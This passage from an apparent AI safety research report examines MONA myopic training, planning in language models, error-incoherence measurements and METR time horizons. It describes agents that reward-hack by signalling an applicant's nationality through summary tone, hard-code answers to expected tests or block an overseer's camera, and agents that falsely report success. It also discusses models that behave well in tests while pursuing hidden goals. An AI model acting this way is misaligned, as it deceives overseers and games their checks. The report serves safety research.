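A developer might want to improve the overseer's estimates by checking an action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting the copy decide on the loan, and using the result as the approval score. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone signaled the applicant's nationality to the copy. The hack returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead. In the theorem's terms, an arrow now ran from a later decision to the approval, which recreated the incentive that MONA removes.

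Farquhar and colleagues order possible overseers by how much their approval depends on results. One of the safest asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. The overseer at the other extreme lets events play out and then rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. An overseer who relies on a prediction market falls in between. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary, correctly forecast a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve a trick they don't understand. A more accurate forecast can therefore be less safe, because MONA's protection depends on the overseer understanding why an action helps.

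Some current work on training agents relies much more heavily on results. In *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, Zhou and Li (2026) train small language models on simulated household and shopping tasks. Most early attempts fail, and a standard method that compares final results provides no useful training signal for more than 90% of the steps in early shopping runs. Zhou and Li give credit to intermediate steps, based partly on how often attempts that reached a similar point later succeeded. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success rates by 4.4 and 5.3 percentage points over an existing method that also credits single steps. These step scores depend on later success, a dependence that MONA has to avoid, though the paper is not about reward hacking. Developers who avoid this dependence may give up similar gains.

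MONA also has limits that a better overseer would not remove. It does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could use its second step alone to write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns a stored answer to each. The developer also has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and a single step can do more harm as systems become more capable.

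MONA also only removes the incentive for long deceptions, so a model that already knows how to carry one out, or that picked up a tendency to do so elsewhere, may still do it.

MONA may also reduce performance. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it badly, so MONA would have discouraged it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the day, which they thought had limited potential for harm, and recommended better monitoring first. They presented the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

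### Short-sighted training without short-sighted behaviour

Myopic training, which credits an action only for its immediate reward, does not always produce myopic behaviour, in which a system acts without regard to later consequences. A MONA agent that restocks the shelves was trained myopically but does not behave myopically. This is intentional, because the overseer supplies the foresight. In other cases, foresight appears that nobody planned.

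Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The score at each position depends only on the next token, but the model can reuse what it computed at earlier positions. Training therefore also adjusts the earlier computation whenever that would improve a later prediction, so it is not fully myopic.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a model's internal activity might contain information about later words. In "pre-caching", the model computes something for use on later words, even though it doesn't help with the current one. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current word also happens to help with later ones. To tell these apart, they trained some models in the usual way and others without the part of the training signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier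 positions. Any drop in the second group's performance measures how much the task depends on pre-caching.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x. With some probability it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it repeats the current number. A small network would struggle to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and store it. The table shows the errors of two-layer networks. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

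| Chance of needing the sum | Error, usual training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The usual training produced accurate models whose internal activity contained the stored sines. The myopic models did little or no better than answering zero. In the 1% case, a model has only about a 10% chance of ever needing a given sine (1 − 0.99¹⁰, own calculation), yet training still taught it to prepare that sine.

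On ordinary text, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, whose apparent foresight came mostly from breadcrumbs. But pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. This is some evidence that larger models are less short-sighted, in a setting where training has always rewarded preparation.

Later work on a much larger model found similar evidence. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often represented candidate rhymes internally before it began the second line. When they suppressed the word it would otherwise have ended on, it wrote a line with a different ending. The model had further training after next-word prediction, so the result doesn't show which stage taught it to plan.

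This doesn't mean that next-word prediction teaches a model to steer events. The training text is fixed, so a prediction can't change which words follow. A model gains from preparing for a difficult word, but it can't gain from making the next word easier to predict unless its outputs affect the data it later receives.

### Incentives that a second layer of training can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this situation. A news recommender that tries to predict clicks can become more accurate by predicting its current audience better or by changing the audience so that its clicks are easier to predict. A myopic learner should ignore the second route, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist.

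In one of their tests, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earns the agent more in the current round, but cooperating raises its reward in the next. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should always defect, and it fails the test if it learns to cooperate. Standard learning methods generally passed, although Q-learning, a common one, sometimes failed.

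The agents often failed when the researchers added population-based training, a second layer that trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. Suppose that defecting earns 1 point immediately and cooperating earns 3 points in the next round (own figures). Over ten rounds, an agent that always defects earns 10 points and one that always cooperates earns 27. Each agent learns only from its immediate reward, but a second layer that compares ten-round totals keeps the cooperators. The combined process therefore favours foresight even though the discount factor is still zero.

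Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of content recommendation, where the second layer made recommenders change users' interests earlier, faster and by more. They tried to prevent this by moving each agent between copies of its environment, so that it wouldn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommendation simulation.

These simulations are small, but companies also choose between versions of a product by their long-term results. Suppose a developer trains 20 MONA agents and releases the one with the best results after three months. In the units that Hubinger and colleagues use, this choice applies about 4.3 bits of optimization for long-term results (own calculation). That is very little compared with a full training run, but it adds up if the developer copies the winner, varies the copies and chooses again many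 times.

### Whether a trained limit survives further training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so a limit learned in one stage has to survive the next. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests this for caution, not short-sightedness. It uses 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as increasing a patient's dose of a drug when the user hasn't given the new dose. One model guessed a dose and changed the record before the experiment's safety training, but asked the user to confirm the amount afterwards.

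Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to be safe, and then trained them to be helpful. He measured how much of the first stage survived as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A value of 0 means helpfulness training erased the whole gain, and a value of 1 means it erased none of it. The average was 0.84, and individual results ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When Plaut reversed the order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived the safety training.

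This is encouraging, because earlier studies of chat models had mostly found that further training easily undoes safety training. But Plaut used one benchmark, one training method and models far from the strongest available, and he has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak. All four models also scored poorly on safety in these tasks, even though their developers had already given them safety training. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Caution learned in conversation apparently did not carry over well to using tools.

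The camera experiment shows that later training can completely replace an earlier habit when its reward opposes that habit. MONA removed a fully learned cheat, and ordinary training could probably teach a MONA agent to cheat in the same way, since cheating earns twice as many points for boxes. Helpfulness training in Plaut's experiment may have weakened the earlier habit less, because asking for a missing detail is fairly helpful. If so, whether a trained limit lasts depends on how much reward the model would earn in later training by dropping it, rather than on how skilled the model becomes.

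### What would keep a system short-sighted

Myopia would be most stable if every stage of training, including later fine-tuning for a particular job, rewarded only immediate results and approval. A single stage of ordinary reinforcement learning on long tasks would restore the incentive to plan around the overseer. Overseers would have to give approval before seeing results, and developers would have to avoid repeatedly selecting versions by their long-term performance. As the system gained skill, steps would also have to become smaller or overseers better, because the theorem does not rule out the agent seeking approval by any means available within a step.

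Even then, a language model might have learned foresight from its earlier training on text, and MONA would discourage using it only when doing so lowers immediate reward or approval. Developers would also have to keep these restrictions even though they reduce performance.

An inexpensive experiment could measure how quickly ordinary training makes a MONA-trained agent lose its short-sightedness. Researchers could train an agent with MONA until it reliably pushes one box into the hole, then switch to ordinary training and count the steps until it learns to block the camera. Repeating this with larger networks would show whether more capable agents change sooner.

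## Measurements of consistency as models grow and tasks lengthen

However far ahead an agent plans, it is a world-optimizer only if it keeps working towards the same result. It therefore matters whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable. Their mistakes are useful evidence. A capable agent that keeps failing in the same way may be pursuing something its developers didn't intend, while failures that vary between attempts look more like accidents.

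### A survey of animals, companies and machines

Many warnings about AI assume that a highly intelligent machine would consistently pursue one goal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, constantly change their aims and sabotage their own plans. His "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

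Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed set of goals could explain an entity's behaviour. (One person did two of these jobs.) Nobody ranked both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot with suggestive results.

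When people rank things by coherence, they may be ranking them by how simple their behaviour is. In the online discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is thirsty, but people may still call it more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier to describe. Sohl-Dickstein similarly worried that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

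The choice of organizations could also have produced the pattern. Suppose an organization becomes well known if it is either clever or well run. A well-known organization that isn't clever is then probably well run, so the two qualities will look opposed among well-known organizations even if they are unrelated in general.

Another commenter argued that the pattern would not make anyone safer even if it were real, because people may be far less coherent than amoebas but still kill them in great numbers by pouring bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein had also allowed for this, suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 1,000 while that share falls from 90% to 30%, effectiveness still rises from 9 to 300 (my figures). Developers and customers also choose systems for something like this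 effectiveness, so very incoherent ones would lose out in the market.

In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub judged the arguments reasonable but too weak to support the conclusion. That seems right, because rankings by eleven people can show how they use the word "coherent", but finding out how AI systems behave requires measuring those systems.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

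Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later made such measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of individual attempts around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct.

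Suppose three models each answer a question many times, each time giving either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. One version of the measure, which uses the Brier score, gives each right attempt an error of 0 and each wrong attempt an error of 2. The table shows how the average error divides (own figures).

| Share of right attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
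| 20% | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

The better models make fewer errors and vary less, but variance makes up a larger share of the error that remains. In this simple case, that share, called error-incoherence, always equals the share of attempts that are correct.

The researchers calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error, so the score can fall as a model improves. Suppose a model always gets 2 questions out of 100 wrong and answers each of the others correctly 90% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 75%. If training raises the 90% to 99% but the model still gets the same 2 questions wrong every time, error-incoherence drops to 33% (own calculation). Those 2 questions make up more of its error only because it now makes far fewer errors on the others.

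### Longer attempts and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were graduate-level science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions on subjects such as whether a model wants to avoid being switched off.

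The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples and made three attempts with each. For SWE-bench, they ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and recorded which automatic tests each program passed. On multiple-choice questions, they also asked the commercial models to give a probability for every option, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing.

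The clearest result is that a model's errors were less consistent on questions it reasoned about for longer. Errors were also less consistent on coding tasks that took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence rose with length at nearly the same rate in models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this example because it was extreme.

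Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at their median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. This is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. For some questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only two of the four options, while a longer one can support any of them. Longer attempts would then spread over more answers whichever model produced them.

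The length effect does not follow just from harder tasks leading to more mistakes, because more mistakes need not be less consistent. A commenter on RobertM's critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that it does and called the effect trivially obvious. In the table above, however, the model that is wrong most often has the lowest error-incoherence. Models could have had a fixed misconception about each hard question, but the measurements suggest that they mostly did not.

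Model size had a less regular effect. The researchers sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easiest questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Errors on the hardest MMLU questions also became less consistent with size in Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, but not in Meta's Llama 3. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

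Errors in the answer key may account for some of the trend on easy questions. The researchers assume that the key is always correct. If a few entries are wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer to those questions will be scored as having some bias that no improvement can remove, and this bias will make up a growing share of its measured error as its other errors disappear.

The researchers also looked for ways to make errors more consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4. Averaging answers helped much more. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Bias stayed the same, and variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts. For the table's model that is right 90% of the time, averaging nine answers would cut variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and total error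 from 0.20 to 0.04, so error-incoherence would fall from 90% to 50%.

In software work, a scaffold can often run several attempts on copies of the code and keep one that passes the tests. Developers can therefore get a more consistent system without a more skilled model, at least where mistakes are reversible and someone can check the result. Averaging over attempts can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a customer's files, even if the other attempts were better.

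### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model learns the right target before or after it learns to reach a target reliably. They trained small networks to imitate a hand-written optimizer, which they saw as a way to build a mesa-optimizer deliberately. The optimizer moves downhill on this function:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a point with four coordinates, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how sharply the function curves in each direction. The function curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so it is shaped like a long, narrow valley. This shape is awkward to descend because the steepest way down mostly points across the valley instead of along it.

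The optimizer took 4,096 fixed-length steps from each of 20,000 random starting points. The researchers wrote each position and step as a string of digits and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the step from the position. They then let each network run by itself for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. The network predicted each step from the position its previous step had reached, so small errors could accumulate.

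Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and as networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. In an invented example where the lowest point of a one-dimensional valley is at 0, a small network might finish three runs at 4, 5 and 6, so nearly all of its error would be bias. A larger one might finish at −½, 0 and ½, so its error would be much smaller but would all be variance. The researchers concluded that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions reliably.

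In this experiment, "variance" means variation across starting points, not across repeated runs. Each network always chose its most likely next digit, so repeated runs from the same point would give the same result. Varying the starting point makes the experiment close to a test of Flint's definition of an optimizing system. By that standard, the larger networks were better optimizing systems than the smaller ones, even though variance made up more of their error.

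RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong aim. The researchers' own account supports him. They report that small networks stall once they can no longer follow the correct path, so in the terms used earlier, these networks were weak rather than misdirected.

The experiment also gave the networks no opportunity to learn a wrong target, because every training example came from an optimizer heading for the same lowest point. CoinRun's training levels, by contrast, fitted two targets equally well. Because the experiment had no such ambiguity, it can't show how often training produces a wrong target when the data allow one, though it does show that long sequences of accurate steps are hard to learn.

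### Whether optimizers are too rare to expect

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model that produces text or actions is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes from one step to the next according to some rule. They argue that systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means that a dynamical system drawn at random has no chance of being such an optimizer, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly one half. They conclude that we should not expect AI systems to act as optimizers without considerable effort, or expect this to be easier to train into them than other properties.

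The argument proves too much, because systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, as the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 points out in a response RobertM quotes. Developers have built both, because training doesn't draw systems at random. A reply from the paper's side accepted this and said the point was that almost every interesting property takes hard work to train. But then the argument gives no reason to think optimization is harder to train than grammar, which language models learned very well.

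The measure-zero argument also applies only to perfect optimizers. A system that comes close to optimizing an objective could be just as worrying, and the set of such systems does not have measure zero. A uniformly random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half, but it has a 2% chance of being within 0.01 of it.

RobertM adds that AI companies are already putting considerable effort into building systems that solve very hard problems over long periods. The reply was that companies work to reduce their models' total error and do little to change how it divides into bias and variance. Even if that is true, it offers limited reassurance, because variance can't be larger than total error. A company that makes its system fail very rarely also makes it very consistent, whichever kind of error it set out to reduce.

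### What a high score can hide

A very capable system could have high error-incoherence. RobertM imagines one with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but the total error is so small that the system does nearly the same thing every time. He asks why this should reassure anyone that the system won't pursue goals contrary to his interests.

The reply was that this would be much better than the reverse. When the system departed from its training, its copies would not all pursue the same wrong goal, and no single copy would pursue one wrong goal for long. This is a reasonable answer for errors that appear in tests, but it doesn't help with a system that behaves well in tests and pursues something else afterwards. By the reply's definition, such deception is bias, because the system consistently achieves an outcome that nobody wanted. But the measurements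 would include that bias only if researchers tested the system in a situation where it stopped pretending.

A score that compares separate attempts can also miss consistency within each one. Suppose an agent picks an unintended target at random at the start of every run and then pursues it for a week (own example). Its failures would differ from run to run, so its error-incoherence would be high, but each run could still do a lot of damage. David Johnston, who defended the paper's relevance in the same discussion, thought such an agent would be unstable, because if it lost track of its goal between runs, it would probably also do so during a run. However, agents often work from written notes, which can preserve a goal throughout one run without passing it on to the next.

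Inconsistency can be a sign of skill. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each option with equal probability, so a perfect player's moves vary as much as possible. This objection is weaker when researchers score results instead of moves. On SWE-bench, for example, two different programs count as the same if they pass the same tests.

RobertM and the researchers also disagree about model size. He argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as those of smaller models. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The researchers replied that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three experimental settings. But those two are the 2023 survey and the imitation optimizer, so the direct evidence from language models remains mixed. In a revised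 summary of their findings, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

Part of the problem may lie in the formula. The main version of the measure uses logarithms and averages a model's attempts in a way that exaggerates its most common answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) explains that if the model names a single option each time and its most common answer is correct, bias almost vanishes and the formula counts the rest of the error as variance. With the smoothing constant that Hägele and colleagues used, a model that answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts and one that does so in 99% both get an error-incoherence of more than 99.9% (own calculation). The score therefore tends to rise with accuracy, even if the model changes its answer less often.

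*An Investigation of Model Coherence* repeated the measurement and found higher error-incoherence in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest, but four alternative measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This is a strong reason to doubt that larger models are becoming more erratic. The flaw probably matters less for the results on reasoning length in the commercial models, because those models gave a probability for every option. No one seems to have repeated the original tests on the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than Sonnet 4 and o4-mini.

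Defenders of the paper have accepted some of the criticism. In one reply, they agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The measure doesn't cover how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. In the same reply, they agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. In a longer reply, they apologized for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, arguing that trends measured in existing systems predict the behaviour of future ones better than thought experiments do.

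*The Hot Mess of AI* now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Its revised abstract still suggests that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments give only weak support for that forecast, since they measured mistakes on tasks with known answers and could not detect a hidden goal.

### Consequences for skill, carry-over and reward

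The measurements fit the missing-skill premise fairly well, at least for weak searchers. Both bias and variance generally fell as models grew, and progress was slower on the hardest questions, as one would expect from models that have not yet mastered them. The measurements do not test the premise for bounded searchers, because every task had a fixed domain and researchers did not look for effects outside it.

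Johnston's defence of the paper concerns the premise that skills carry over to new situations better than intended goals do. If that is true, capable systems should fail as the CoinRun agents did, competently and always in the same direction. Scattered failures count against this, though he considered the paper extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. None of the tasks put an unfamiliar obstacle between an agent and an outcome it had been pursuing. Researchers could test this by withdrawing a permission halfway through each of 30 runs and comparing the failures. The agent would look more like a world-optimizer if most runs ended in the same unauthorized result than if each ended in a different one.

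The results fit the premise that training rewards removing the limitation. Inconsistency is a form of error, so a developer who rewards success on long tasks also rewards consistency, and companies want agents that can finish longer tasks. But what an agent does consistently depends on what its training rewarded. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. But they worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, the second part will come to make up most of the error, because greater capability shrinks both the first part and the variance. The programming agent that wrote the same easy test ten times already failed in this way, and did so consistently because its training rewarded that behavior.

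## Measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete

Agents need skill and consistency to finish long tasks, because a single mistake can spoil the task if the agent doesn't notice and repair it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can complete, and that length has risen steeply. Soares expected success at long tasks to come with persistent pursuit of outcomes. Whether METR's figures support him depends on why agents fail and why newer ones fail less.

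### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

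Here t is the human working time, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

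*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The table continues the series. Its first four values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the next three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's data as of October 2026.

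| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
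| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to place the model on the curve. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why its interval is wide.

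The difficulty of multiplying an AI system's time horizon by a given factor also depends on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

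### Testing for a constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then halves with every further h minutes:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h becomes a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. If so, training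 could lengthen the horizon just by lowering the failure rate.

The idea can be tested with a second point on the curve. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322 × h

METR first measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. From that figure, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The table compares the predicted and measured 80% horizons for other models (the predictions are this report's own calculations). In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which the last three rows use.

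| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original tasks | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, newer tasks | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2, newer tasks | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
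| Claude Opus 4.6, newer tasks | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Every measured value is below the prediction, though the measurements are noisy and two of the intervals include the predicted value. The assumption of a single constant failure rate therefore seems too simple. These models fail surprisingly often on short tasks, given how well they do on long ones.

The gap matters because a world-optimizer has to succeed much more than half the time. At a constant failure rate, the 289-minute horizon would imply a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the measured values of 27 and 289 minutes, gives about 7 seconds (own calculation). Both figures are extrapolations. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

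### Failure rates that fall, or tasks that differ

One explanation for the gap is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, tested this with a curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and at about 0.37 for humans. Larger and more powerful models had lower failure rates overall, but k did not depend on their size. By this analysis, newer models make fewer errors throughout a task, but the way their failure rate changes during the task has not become more like that of humans.

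The analysis persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, but Opus 4.5 puzzled him. Its 80% horizon of 27 minutes had led him to expect a value of k closer to that of humans, yet Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. METR's newer tasks make this less puzzling. With k at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes (own calculation), close to the 49 minutes that METR measured.

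Another explanation, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper, is that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 minutes on the quarter of tasks that suit it badly and 494 minutes on the rest (this report's own figures). Its failure rate is constant within every task. Across all tasks, it succeeds on 80% of those that take 27 minutes and 50% of those that take 289, as Opus 4.5 did. Longer tasks don't make this agent more dependable, because it fails most of the unsuitable tasks early and extra length then mainly affects the suitable ones, where its failure rate is low.

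Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve alone can't distinguish these explanations, however accurately METR measures it. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish them. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two attempts at the same 27-minute task will both succeed as often as one attempt at a 54-minute task of the same kind, because either way the agent has to work for 54 minutes without failing. In the invented example, both success rates are 72%. If the failure rate fell during a task, the single long attempt would succeed more often than the pair of short ones.

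Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. For the five strongest models on the original tasks, pairs of attempts succeeded more often than a constant failure rate allows. This could mean mistakes accumulate during a task, or that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. The finding depends on several assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones. On the newer tasks, the finding disappears for all ten leading models when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times.

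I think Zhao's argument is a good reason not to infer from the shape of METR's curve that models are becoming more dependable. Horizons have increased whether or not Zhao is right. Newer models fail much less often on tasks of a given length, as the missing-skill premise predicts for weak searchers.

### Fewer mistakes or better recovery

A lower failure rate can come from making fewer mistakes or from repairing more of them. One agent might meet an obstacle in 2% of steps and recover from 90% of them, while another meets one in 0.4% of steps and recovers from half. Both would fail at 0.2% of steps and have a 50% horizon of about 346 steps (own figures). Soares's argument concerns recovery, so it would apply much better to the first agent, but a horizon measurement wouldn't show that the two differ.

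Kwa and colleagues attributed the increase in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, measured persistence, dexterity and adaptability with separate exercises. Across the models tested, scores on an adaptability exercise had a 0.95 correlation with SWE-bench scores, so either score accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other.

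But one exercise that takes about ten steps also correlated strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds of steps, which strengthens the suspicion that the exercises measured general ability. The researchers also used the exercises to predict SWE-bench scores, and the predictions were correct but had large error bars.

Newer tests suggest that recovery is still a weakness. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark from November, has 69 software tasks in which an agent carries out 5 to 15 requests in order, each building on its earlier code. Nine leading models often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. Some of this is expected, since an agent with a 90% chance of passing each of ten steps completes all ten only 35% of the time (own figures). But the failing agents often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations,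 so they didn't notice the errors they needed to recover from.

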